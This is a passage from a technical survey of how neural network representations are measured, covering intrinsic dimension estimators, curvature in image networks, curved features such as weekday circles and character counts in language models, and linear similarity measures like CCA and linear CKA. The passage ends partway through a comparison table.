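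Expansion alone cannot change the estimate, however. Doubling every activation doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios as they were. The points must spread out more in some directions than in others, so Schulte and Rügamer turned to a measure of how evenly the variance is distributed, the von Neumann entropy. If the principal components hold shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the variance, the entropy is

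−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of the components' variance shares is zero when one component holds all the variance and about 2.3 when ten components hold equal shares. In the three language models, this entropy rose and fell with depth much as the estimated intrinsic dimension did, and the two also moved together in convolutional networks and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the estimates reflect how variance is spread across linear directions.

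Their evidence is that the curves look similar, but earlier experiments show that entropy cannot fully explain the ID estimates. Entropy depends only on the variance along each principal component. Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial Gaussian points with the same variances as the real activations, and therefore the same entropy, but the TwoNN estimate for the artificial points was a hundred times larger. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in a sentence, the ID fell while the linear dimension rose. The spread of variance may well account for changes between layers, but it does not determine the size of the estimate.

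### Dimension at the scale of the sample

An estimate can rise when the true dimension does not. If 1,000 points are scattered uniformly at random over a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.0005, or five times the width of the strip. Nearly all neighbours therefore lie along the strip, and TwoNN gives a value close to 1. With enough points, neighbours would be much closer together than the strip is wide, and the estimate would rise towards 2, the strip's true dimension.

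Stretching the short side by a factor of 10,000 turns the strip into a unit square, where neighbours lie in every direction and the estimate is close to 2. The stretch is a linear map that a single layer could carry out, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after it. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about balls much smaller than the width of the strip. With 1,000 points, hardly any ball that small contains a second point. With a million points on the original strip, the average distance to the nearest neighbour would be a twentieth of the width, and TwoNN would give about 2 without any stretching.

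The example of the strip suggests a reply to Schulte and Rügamer. An estimate describes the data only at the scale of the distance between neighbouring points, as the test with randomly brightened MNIST digits suggested. A layer cannot create a new direction of variation, but it can amplify one that was too small to affect the estimate, and so raise the estimate.

Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues make almost the same remark in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*. If one coordinate of a manifold is multiplied by a large factor, the manifold appears one-dimensional. A network that undid the stretch would raise the estimate without changing the dimension. They call the stretched direction spurious, and they also examined artificial data that has no such directions. In this data, the Random Hierarchy Model, each class label expands into a group of features,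 each feature into a group of simpler ones, and so on, with several interchangeable groups at every step. They estimated dimension from how quickly the distance between neighbours shrank as they added points. In a trained convolutional network, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

This was one network trained on one version of the task, but the result agrees with the MNIST test, where the rise appeared only with the added brightness. Like text, the inputs of the Random Hierarchy Model are finite strings of symbols, so their true dimension is zero. The estimated dimension still fell as the network learned to treat interchangeable groups of symbols alike, which is a real simplification of the data.

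Ordinary photographs seem to behave like the brightened digits. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) adjusted ImageNet photographs of koalas to have the same average pixel value and contrast. One of their estimates rose from 25 to 72 and another from 45 to 70, although this adjustment adds no new way for the images to differ. Their estimators use angles between neighbours as well as distances, so TwoNN might respond less strongly.

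The reply removes the contradiction, and there is another reason to accept it. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* that, strictly speaking, noise in every direction makes a dataset's dimension equal to the ambient dimension. A camera sensor adds a little noise to each pixel, so a set of photographs may strictly have about as many dimensions as each photograph has pixels. People who call images low-dimensional don't mean to deny this. Any useful claim about the dimension of images has to ignore variation below some size.

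If we accept the reply, however, the estimate is no longer a property of the representation alone, since it also depends on the number of inputs. An invertible linear map can also change it, so two layers that hold the same information can have different estimates. A single figure is informative only if it stays steady over a range of sample sizes, as the estimate of about 19 did at the fourth pooling layer of VGG-16.

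The reply also doesn't address the underestimation in high dimensions. A 50-dimensional ball is equally wide in all directions, so the estimator has no narrow direction to miss, yet its estimate is still too low. Both objections apply to the peaks of 100 or more in the middle layers.

### Estimators that claim less bias

Ong and colleagues address the shortfall with an estimator called L2N2. In its simplest form, it uses the same ratio μ as TwoNN. TwoNN averages log μ, whose expected value is 1/d. L2N2 averages −log(log μ), whose expected value is log d + 0.577, so subtracting 0.577 from the average and taking the exponential gives an estimate of d. Ong and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the true dimension on any smooth manifold, provided the density of points stays between two positive bounds. The Levina–Bickel estimator has the same guarantee, so the proof does not show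 which is better with a few thousand points.

For samples of that size, L2N2 replaces the theoretical relation between the average and log d with a straight line fitted to Gaussian samples of known dimension. On 24 artificial manifolds with dimensions from 1 to 70 and 2,500 points each, L2N2 had an average error of 10.0%, compared with 11.0% for TwoNN and 16.0% for Levina–Bickel. Its advantage was clearer on spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, where it recovered the right values while the other two underestimated by more as the dimension rose. But the fitted line depends on the range of dimensions used to fit it, so the user needs a rough idea of the dimension beforehand.

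They also tested the estimates on MNIST digits with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Reconstruction errors were about 21% higher when the network kept only as many numbers as TwoNN estimated than when it kept as many as L2N2 estimated. Keeping even more numbers did not reduce the errors further, so TwoNN's estimates for these digits are probably too low. Ong and colleagues applied L2N2 to images and speech recordings rather than to the activations of trained networks.

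Huang and colleagues start from DANCo, an older method that simulates a ball of points for each candidate dimension and picks the ball whose distances to neighbours, and angles between them, best match the data. Each ball has as many points as the data, so it has much the same shortfall, and the two errors largely cancel. On 24 artificial manifolds, DANCo's average error was 6.3%, against 11.1% for TwoNN. Ong and colleagues, who took their DANCo figures from an earlier survey, found that DANCo did slightly worse than TwoNN at 2,500 points, so the ranking depends on the settings.

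The errors cancel only if the data resemble a ball. Huang and colleagues took a flat, 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud and multiplied each point by its own random factor, much as differences in contrast would. DANCo then gave an estimate of 22.8, while a variant that ignores the average angle gave 66.7. When they divided the random factors out, DANCo's estimate rose to 71.9.

Huang and colleagues then applied their methods to AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets, using 500 images at a time. The estimates that disregarded the average angle still rose and then fell with depth. At the peak they ranged from 115 to 248, compared with only 17 to 37 when the calibration also matched the average angle. Calibration has therefore not settled the peak's height. Huang and colleagues cite the theorem and use the curves to study geometry and sensitivity to calibration.

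Schulte and Rügamer propose that a sound estimator should at least never show an increase in dimension from one layer to the next. To meet this demanding requirement on the strip, an estimator would have to detect the strip's width from 1,000 points, and it would then also count a slight blur around a curve as a second dimension.

### What is left of the first premise

The theorem partly supports the claim that representations have low intrinsic dimension, because no layer can have a higher dimension than its inputs. But the dimension of the inputs is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report that the Levina–Bickel estimator gives 13 to 14 for MNIST, while Jan Stanczuk and colleagues used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and obtained 66 to 152 for individual digits. Even the highest estimate is well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

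The shortfall alone cannot explain the low values in trained networks, because TwoNN returned high values for the Gaussian points used by Ansuini and colleagues.

Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. Over the distances between a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, activations vary in far fewer directions than there are units. This weaker form is enough for the argument against linear comparison, because researchers compute similarity scores from samples of about the same size. Claims about how dimension changes from layer to layer are much less secure, since the estimate may rise just because a layer has amplified small differences, or fall because it has shrunk them without removing them.

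The theorem largely leaves the mismatch with linear dimension unaffected, because it concerns changes between layers and the mismatch is between two figures for the same layer. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension is about 18 and the linear dimension is about 200, so the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about eleven to explain the gap. Doimo's test on a 50-dimensional cube gave an estimate of 34, which suggests a much smaller error in this range. Short directions cannot explain the gap either, since the Gaussian points had the same long and short directions as the real activations but received a far higher estimate.

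A low estimate can also occur alongside a high linear dimension without any curvature. The rescaled Gaussian cloud of Huang and colleagues is flat and needs about 60 principal components to capture 90% of its variance, but DANCo estimated its dimension at 22.8. Estimates based on distances alone are less vulnerable to this error, and one that Huang and colleagues tried on the same cloud gave 71.2. The threefold gap is also much smaller than the tenfold to hundredfold gaps in trained networks.

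## How curved the representations are

The evidence for curvature so far is the large gap between linear dimension and estimated intrinsic dimension in trained image networks. Noise or separate clusters can produce such a gap without any curvature.

### What else can widen the gap

If points on a flat sheet have a variance of 1 in each of two directions, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in each of a hundred other directions raises the linear dimension from 2 to 72. The noise makes up a third of the total variance. But noise of this size also raises the estimated ID. With 2,000 points, neighbours on the clean sheet would be about 0.04 apart, while the noise alone separates two points by about 1.4, so TwoNN would mostly measure the noise and return a value far above 2.

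Noise can therefore produce both a low estimated ID and a high linear dimension only if it is small compared with the distance between neighbours, which can happen when there are few inputs and the manifold has many dimensions. If noise caused the gap between the two dimensions, the estimated ID should rise as inputs are added. If bending caused it, the estimate should stay level, as it did in the trained networks that Ansuini and colleagues studied.

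Clusters are harder to rule out. Suppose the points form fifty small flat discs whose centres are all equally far from one another. TwoNN gives an ID of 2, because a point's nearest neighbours lie in its own disc. The fifty centres spread equally over 49 directions, so the linear dimension is about 45. The late layers of an image classifier may well resemble this, since training pushes the activations for photographs of the same category together. A researcher can check by computing both dimensions within one category. A single flat cluster has a linear dimension no higher than its ID, so any excess that remains must come from bending or noise. A researcher can also feed in inputs that change gradually from one category to another and see whether the activations move steadily between the clusters or jump.

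An estimator that underestimates the ID would also widen the gap. Running the estimator on artificial points from a flat space of known dimension shows how large this error is, and it appears too small to explain the gap in the last hidden layer of VGG-16.

Even when bending causes the gap, the size of the gap is a poor measure of how sharp the bends are. Circles of radius 1 and radius 100 have the same gap, but the larger one is almost straight over short distances.

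### Measuring curvature in image networks

Ilya Kaufman and Omri Azencot measured the bending itself in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*. The curvature of a circle of radius r is 1/r, so tighter bends have higher values. For a surface, imagine a flat plane resting against it at one point. Close to that point, the height of the surface above the plane is approximately

½(k₁u² + k₂v²),

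where u and v are distances along two suitably chosen perpendicular directions in the plane. The numbers k₁ and k₂ are the principal curvatures. On a sphere of radius r both have size 1/r. On a cylinder one has size 1/r and the other is zero, even though a cylinder unrolls into a flat sheet. Principal curvatures therefore describe extrinsic geometry.

A d-dimensional manifold in a layer of D units can bend in any of the D − d directions perpendicular to it, and it has d principal curvatures for each direction. Kaufman and Azencot averaged the absolute values of all d(D − d) curvatures to get the mean absolute principal curvature (MAPC).

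Fitting the height formula requires many points very close together, but the images in standard collections differ too much from one another, so the researchers made 1,024 near-copies of each image. They used singular value decomposition to break each image into patterns ranked by strength, then deleted every possible combination of the ten weakest. They passed the copies through the network. They set d at each layer by running TwoNN on the original images, then used the copies to find the directions along the manifold and fit the height formula by regression. On ellipsoids, whose curvature is known exactly, the error shrank quickly as the number of points grew.

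In a ResNet18 trained ten times on CIFAR-10, MAPC was 0.00016 at the input, roughly 0.1 through most of the network and 3.0 at the output. Three VGG and three ResNet architectures, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, all showed the same rise, long plateau and final jump. In untrained VGG networks, curvature matched that of the trained ones for the first half of their depth, then fell to almost zero. In untrained ResNets, it stayed level and then dropped at the last layer. Training therefore produces the high curvature at the output.

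The copies of one image differ only in which of ten fixed patterns they contain, so before the first layer they all lie in a flat ten-dimensional space. Their near-zero curvature at the input follows from this construction and is not evidence about whether natural images form a curved manifold. In later layers, MAPC measures how much the network has bent this initially flat patch.

The patch also has to be large enough to show curvature, because VGG and ResNet networks are linear within small regions of input space and change slope only at the borders between them. A patch that fits inside one region stays exactly flat. Measured curvature therefore depends on scale, as estimated ID does.

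MAPC also depends on the size of the activations and the width of the layer. Doubling every activation halves every principal curvature without changing the shape. Width matters because MAPC is an average over perpendicular directions. A circle of radius 1 has a MAPC of 1 in a plane, but in a layer of 512 units it bends in only one of 511 perpendicular directions, so its MAPC is about 0.002. ResNet18 narrows from 512 units to 10 at its output on CIFAR-10, which could account for some of the final jump. The narrowing cannot account for all of the jump, because untrained networks narrow in the same way and end up nearly flat.

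### Curvature, accuracy and the dimension gap

Kaufman and Azencot divided the jump in MAPC between the last two layers by the network's average MAPC. Within each family of architectures, networks with a larger normalised jump tended to be more accurate. The jump also grew during training as accuracy improved. A ResNet50 trained with standard regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) had a normalised jump of 14, compared with 8 without regularisation. Mixup, which trains on blended pairs of images, made most layers about ten times flatter, but the normalised jump was still 13. Accuracy therefore seems to correlate more with the normalised jump than with the network's overall curvature.

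They also trained the six architectures on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 10 to 100 categories, in steps of 10, and again found that accuracy and the normalised jump rose together. This result is harder to interpret because fewer categories make the task easier but also narrow the output layer, if it has one unit per category. A narrower layer can have a higher MAPC for that reason alone.

Their most important finding for the argument against linear comparison is that curvature did not follow the dimension gap. In ResNet18, the difference between linear dimension and estimated ID, divided by the ID, was high in both of the first two layers examined, but MAPC was very low in one and much higher in the other. In the last three layers, the two measures tended weakly to move in opposite directions. If the near-copies made the input look flat, the mismatch in the first two layers is weaker evidence,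 but this cannot explain the mismatch in the last three.

MAPC and the dimension gap can disagree because MAPC describes a small patch around one image, while linear dimension describes the spread of the whole dataset. A manifold can be nearly flat in every small patch and still turn through many directions over its full length, as a large circle does. Separate clusters would also widen the dimension gap without changing MAPC. The dimension gap is therefore a poor guide to which layers have the most curved representations.

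### Why some codes must bend

Theory gives a reason to expect representations in the brain to be strongly curved. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, analysed populations of neurons that together encode a few variables, such as an animal's position. They proved that the number of principal components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of encoded variables.

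The proof depends on the neurons' tuning curves, which describe how strongly each neuron responds to each value of a variable. In one version, all the tuning curves have the same shape, and both their centres and the inputs are spread evenly over the possible values. In another version, a neuron's response is the product of separate responses to each variable. De and Chaudhuri leave out noise, which would only raise the linear dimension further.

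Head-direction cells are the simplest case. Each cell responds only when the animal faces close to the cell's preferred direction, so as the animal turns, one small group of neurons stops firing and another starts. Two headings that activate no neurons in common have perpendicular activation vectors, so the path through activation space keeps turning into new directions. The path has an ID of 1 however narrow the tuning is, but narrower tuning makes it visit more perpendicular directions.

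To count those directions, consider the covariance between two neurons. It depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, so each row of the covariance matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of such a matrix are waves around the ring, with p = 0, 1, 2 and so on complete cycles. Each wave's share of the variance comes from the Fourier transform of the covariance, the standard way of splitting a curve into waves. If the tuning curves are Gaussian and their width σ is measured as a fraction of the ring, the variance is proportional to

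exp(−4π²σ²p²).

Every p above zero counts twice, once for a sine and once for a cosine. When tuning is wide, this expression shrinks quickly as p grows, so a few slow waves are enough to reach the 90% threshold. Narrower tuning requires more waves. Adding up the terms gives a linear dimension of about 0.37/σ at that threshold, or about 7 for a width of one-twentieth of the ring and 37 for a width of one-hundredth.

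With D variables, each wave has a number of cycles for each variable, so it corresponds to a point on a D-dimensional grid. Points farther from the centre have less variance each, but there are many more of them. Most of the variance lies at a distance proportional to √D/σ, and the number of grid points within that distance grows exponentially with D. For eight variables and quite broad tuning, De and Chaudhuri calculate that capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 components.

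The linear dimension grows exponentially unless the tuning is so wide that every neuron responds appreciably to every value. It also cannot exceed the number of neurons.

Trained image networks seem to be far from this extreme. If the linear dimension merely doubled with each added intrinsic dimension, the last hidden layer of VGG-16, which has an estimated ID of 18, would need 2¹⁸, or 262,144, components. It needs only about 200, although it has 4,096 units, so its units probably do not have narrow tuning curves spread evenly over eighteen variables. Principal component analysis has also worked well on many brain recordings. De and Chaudhuri suggest that this may be because the experiments varied too few things at once, or because some brain areas use flatter codes. Their theorem gives a reason to look for curvature where units respond to narrow ranges of a quantity, but it does not show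 that a particular network's representations are curved.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Much research on language models assumes the opposite. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that each concept a model represents lies along a single line in activation space, and that each activation vector is a sum of the few concepts active at that moment.

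Evidence that concepts correspond to straight directions goes back to early word embeddings such as Word2vec. Engels and colleagues cite later studies that found directions for the truth of a statement, the longitude and latitude of places, people's birth years and the positions of pieces in the board game Othello. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's vectors have a recognisable meaning, which also supports the hypothesis.

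Language models could show a large gap between ID and linear dimension even if the hypothesis were entirely true. Suppose each activation vector combines 20 of 4,000 concepts, and every concept has its own perpendicular direction. Vectors that share the same 20 concepts fill a flat 20-dimensional region, while the whole collection extends in 4,000 directions. With enough points for near neighbours to share their active concepts, an ID estimator would return about 20. The gap that Lee and colleagues found in the Pythia models is therefore weak evidence of curvature, and stronger evidence has to come from individual concepts.

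### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues looked for concepts whose representations do not fit on a line. They grouped the dictionary vectors of sparse autoencoders by direction, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the correct order. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

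To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. The researchers then moved a day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

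However, the seven points on the circle may be just seven clusters rather than parts of a continuous curve. Engels and colleagues found a hint of continuity in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested for continuity in Llama-3.1-8B with sentences that gave a day and a clock time. Clock time shifted a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

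Gupta and colleagues also collected about 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. They replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the part of the activation that all seven versions shared. The remaining activations formed seven clusters, with hardly anything between them. Activations for sentences that expressed doubt between two days moved from one of the days towards the centre of the circle, so they did not fill the space between the clusters either.

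Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that days of the week may be an unfavourable test, because there are only seven and language seldom refers to anything between them. Even so, the best-known example of a curved feature turns out to be closer to a flat arrangement of clusters than to a continuous curve. This doesn't mean the circle is an illusion, and the evidence that models use it in arithmetic still stands.

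### Curves for quantities

The evidence is better for quantities that take many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line. For each count from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activation vectors after layer 2. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance.

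The evidence against noise and clusters is stronger for this curve than for the weekday circle. Averaging over many texts removes most of the noise. Neighbouring counts have similar activations, and probes trained to identify the count were typically off by about five characters, so the counts do not form separate clusters. The model also uses the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted its main directions, predictions became much worse where a line break was due and hardly changed elsewhere. When they replaced the average activation for one count with the average for another within the six dimensions, the model's prediction of whether the line would break changed.

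They attribute the bending to the need to tell counts apart. On a straight line, 150 clearly separated positions would require some very long activation vectors, which the model's normalisation steps would shrink. A curve that turns into new directions keeps neighbouring counts distinct while the vectors stay similar in length. Ten features from a sparse autoencoder each responded to a limited range of counts, and together they covered the curve. De and Chaudhuri analysed this kind of tuning, which here is confined to a few dimensions. Curvature also helps with the calculation, since attention can rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width.

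In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed produced another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first.

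To test whether the curvature mattered, Sarfati and colleagues took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards those for 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the standard deviation of the predictions was well above the intended 100. Moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100. A straight path could have worked in principle. Apart from a term that does not depend on x, the logarithm of the probability of a number x is xμ/σ² − x²/2σ², which changes along a straight line as the mean μ changes and σ stays fixed. The straight path therefore failed because of how this model arranged its activations, not because the task required a curve. The experiment used artificial lists of numbers, and the researchers leave open whether beliefs expressed in ordinary language have the same geometry.

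### When straight and curved descriptions both hold

A linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of activations, recovered Haiku's character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation. On this evidence alone, the count would look like a straight direction. A spiral staircase shows how both descriptions can be true. Let a point move along the curve

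(cos t, sin t, t).

The third coordinate gives t exactly, so a linear probe can recover t perfectly even though the path curves throughout. Similarly, a successful probe for birth year or latitude shows that some direction tracks the quantity, but the activations may not lie along that direction.

Reading the angle t on a closed circle takes two directions, because any single direction gives a weighted sum of cos t and sin t, which takes nearly all its values twice in one turn. Engels and colleagues therefore call their circles linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and reject only the claim that one dimension is enough. Whether one dimension is enough is hardly in question for a concept with two values, such as true and false, because two clusters always lie on a line.

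A probe can also work well on one part of a curve but poorly on the rest. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to distinguish nine means, with accuracy rising from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 was less useful for values farther from that range. The direction that separated nearby values changed along the curve.

Curvature can also vary within one model. Haiku's late layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and these representations bend only moderately. A flat boundary between them predicted correct line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

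### How far premise 2 holds

Premise 2 is well supported for convolutional image networks. The dimension gap remains after the checks for noise and estimator bias, and Kaufman and Azencot found bending within small patches, where clusters cannot produce it. The amount of curvature is much less certain, because their measure depends on layer width and activation size, and their patches consist of artificial copies of images.

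For language models, the evidence of curvature is limited to particular features. The character-count curve and the curves for numerical distributions are convincing examples, and the weekday circle is a weaker one. None of them shows that the representation of ordinary text is curved as a whole. The dimension gap does not show this either, since sparse sums of straight directions would also produce it. A similarity score reflects all the variation among its inputs, so curves that occupy a handful of directions will affect it only if the inputs vary strongly along them.

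## What linear similarity measures count as the same

Some similarity measures give more weight to directions along which the activations vary more, and others count every direction equally. A curve that occupies only a few low-variance directions may therefore affect one measure's score but not another's. The measures also differ in which transformations of a representation leave the score unchanged, and so in which representations they count as the same.

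Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same N inputs. X has p columns and Y has q, one per unit, with p ≤ q. Researchers centre both matrices by subtracting each unit's average activation from its column. Adding the same vector to all of a layer's activation vectors therefore does not change the similarity score.

### What "linear" means

Linear similarity measures detect only linear correspondences between representations, although the networks themselves are nonlinear and their activations may follow any curve. Linear regression, CCA, Procrustes similarity and linear CKA all depend on the matrix XᵀY, whose entry in row i and column j is N times the covariance between unit i of the first layer and unit j of the second. If every entry is zero, all four measures give 0, even when one representation completely determines the other.

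Suppose one layer places its inputs on the circle (cos t, sin t), with t spread evenly over a full turn, and another layer places the same inputs at (cos 2t, sin 2t). The first point determines the second, since cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1 and sin 2t = 2 sin t cos t. These formulas are nonlinear, though, and no weighted sum of cos t and sin t correlates with cos 2t or sin 2t, so all four scores are 0. All four would be 1 if the second layer held a rotated copy of the first layer's points, or if the two layers held sheets rolled up in the same way.

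### Which transformations leave a score unchanged

Klabunde and colleagues arrange the usual transformations in a hierarchy. The mildest only reorders the units. Rotation, which here includes reflection, covers every reordering and preserves all distances and angles between activation vectors. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which preserves angles and changes all distances in proportion. An invertible linear map can combine rotation with uniform scaling, and it can also stretch some directions more than others, turning a circle into an ellipse. It cannot flatten the circle into a line, because then no map could recover the original points.

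A measure that ignores only the order of units has to match them one to one. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the most stringent notion of similarity. The common linear measures are more permissive.

### Regression and CCA

Linear regression predicts each unit of one layer from a weighted sum of the units of the other. If B is the matrix of weights, the score for predicting Y from X is

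R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all choices of B, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix A. A score of 1 means that every unit of Y is exactly a weighted sum of units of X, and a score of 0 means that the prediction is no better than each unit's average.

Applying an invertible linear map to X does not change this score, because B can undo the map. Stretching Y along one direction does change it, because errors in that direction then make up more of the total error. Predicting X from Y generally gives a different score.

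CCA treats the two layers alike. It finds one weighted sum of the units of X and one of the units of Y whose values across the inputs have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the pair with the next-highest correlation, ρ₂, among weighted sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has p pairs. The usual score is the mean,

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p,

although some researchers average the squares. A score of 1 means that every unit of the narrower layer is a weighted sum of units of the wider one, and a score of 0 means that no unit of either layer has any correlation with a unit of the other. Any invertible linear map of either layer leaves the score unchanged, since different weights can produce the same sums.

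This permissiveness is a problem when there are few inputs. If a researcher gives 500 inputs to two layers of 512 units each, weighted sums of the units in either layer can usually produce any centred list of 500 numbers. CCA then finds 499 perfect correlations, whatever the networks have learned. Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure that disregards invertible linear maps has this problem. When layers have at least as many linearly independent units as there are inputs, such a measure gives every pair of them the same score. Adding inputs is not always practical, because some convolutional layers have more units than there are images in the training set.

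For SVCCA, Raghu and colleagues regarded the minor principal components as noise and kept only enough components to explain 99% of the variance. If X̃ and Ỹ are the reduced matrices,

SVCCA(X, Y) = mean CCA(X̃, Ỹ).

Scores of 1 and 0 mean the same as in CCA, but only for the components that remain. Rotation and uniform scaling don't change the score, but other invertible linear maps can, because stretching one direction may bring it above the threshold or push another below it.

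Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps all the correlations but counts a correlation more heavily when its weighted sums account for more of the activity in one of the layers. It is close to regression, because squaring both the correlations and the terms that make up their weights gives exactly the R² for predicting that layer from the other, as Kornblith and colleagues showed.

### Procrustes and linear CKA

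Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation Q that brings one cloud of points as close as possible to the other. If the layers differ in width, a researcher can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. The smallest squared distance is

min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S(XᵀY),

where S(A) is the sum of the singular values of A, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Uniform scaling changes this distance, so researchers often first divide each matrix by its norm, ‖X‖ or ‖Y‖. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and the corresponding similarity is

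Procrustes similarity = S(XᵀY) / (‖X‖·‖Y‖).

A score of 1 means that rotation and uniform scaling turn one representation into the other, and a score of 0 means that no unit of one correlates with any unit of the other.

Williams and colleagues show that CCA amounts to whitening both representations and then applying Procrustes. Whitening rotates and stretches a cloud of points until its variance is the same in every direction, which removes the differences that affect Procrustes but not CCA. Partial whitening gives a continuous range of measures between Procrustes and CCA.

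Linear CKA starts from pairs of inputs. The matrix XXᵀ has N rows and N columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activation vectors for inputs i and j. The dot product is large when both vectors lie far from the average in similar directions. Linear CKA treats XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

linear CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖·‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖).

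The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A score of 1 means that the dot products in one layer are a fixed multiple of those in the other, which happens exactly when the two representations differ only by rotation and uniform scaling. A score of 0 again means that no unit of one layer has any correlation with a unit of the other. (Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a nonlinear kernel.)

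The first form of the formula compares pairs of inputs, but the second contains only covariances between units. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) note that most measures either fit a mapping between units, as regression, CCA and Procrustes do, or compare matrices of similarities between inputs, as CKA does. For linear measures, this difference matters less than it seems, because the same covariances determine both linear CKA and the Procrustes score.

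### How variance affects the score

CCA and linear CKA can also be written in terms of principal components. For component i of X, list the positions of all N inputs along it and scale the list to length 1. Call the result uᵢ, and let λᵢ be N times the variance along that component. Define vⱼ and μⱼ in the same way for Y. The squared dot product (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is then the squared correlation between the inputs' positions along the two components. Kornblith and colleagues derive

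mean squared CCA = Σ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

linear CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² · √Σμⱼ²),

where the sums run over all components. Both formulas use the same correlations, but only linear CKA multiplies them by the variances. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, describe the two measures in the same way. In linear CKA, a match between two components that each hold 30% of the variance counts 900 times as much as an equally good match between two that each hold 1%.

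A small example shows how far apart the two scores can be. Let X follow a circle and let Y follow the same circle with a second, faster circular motion added in two further directions:

X: (cos t, sin t)

Y: (cos t, sin t, a·cos 2t, a·sin 2t).

Again t is spread evenly over a full turn, and a sets the size of the added motion. Both curves are closed loops on which t locates every point.

CCA pairs cos t with cos t and sin t with sin t. X has only two directions to match, and both correlations are 1, so mean CCA is 1 for every value of a.

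For linear CKA, the variance is 1/2 in each direction of the circle and a²/2 in each added direction. Leaving out the factors of N, which cancel, the top of the fraction is (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. The two square roots below it are √(1/2) and √((1 + a⁴)/2), so the score is

linear CKA = 1/√(1 + a⁴).

Linear CKA is about 0.71 at a = 1 and 0.24 at a = 2. Regression gives 1 for predicting X from Y, because Y contains both coordinates of X. Predicting Y from X gives 1/(1 + a²), because regression can predict only the original circle, which accounts for that share of Y's variance. Procrustes similarity is 1/√(1 + a²).

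| Measure | Transformations that leave the score unchanged | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA (99%) | Rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R², predicting X from Y | Any invertible linear map of Y; rotation and uniform scaling of X | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R², predicting Y from X | Any invertible linear map of X; rotation and uniform scaling of Y | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
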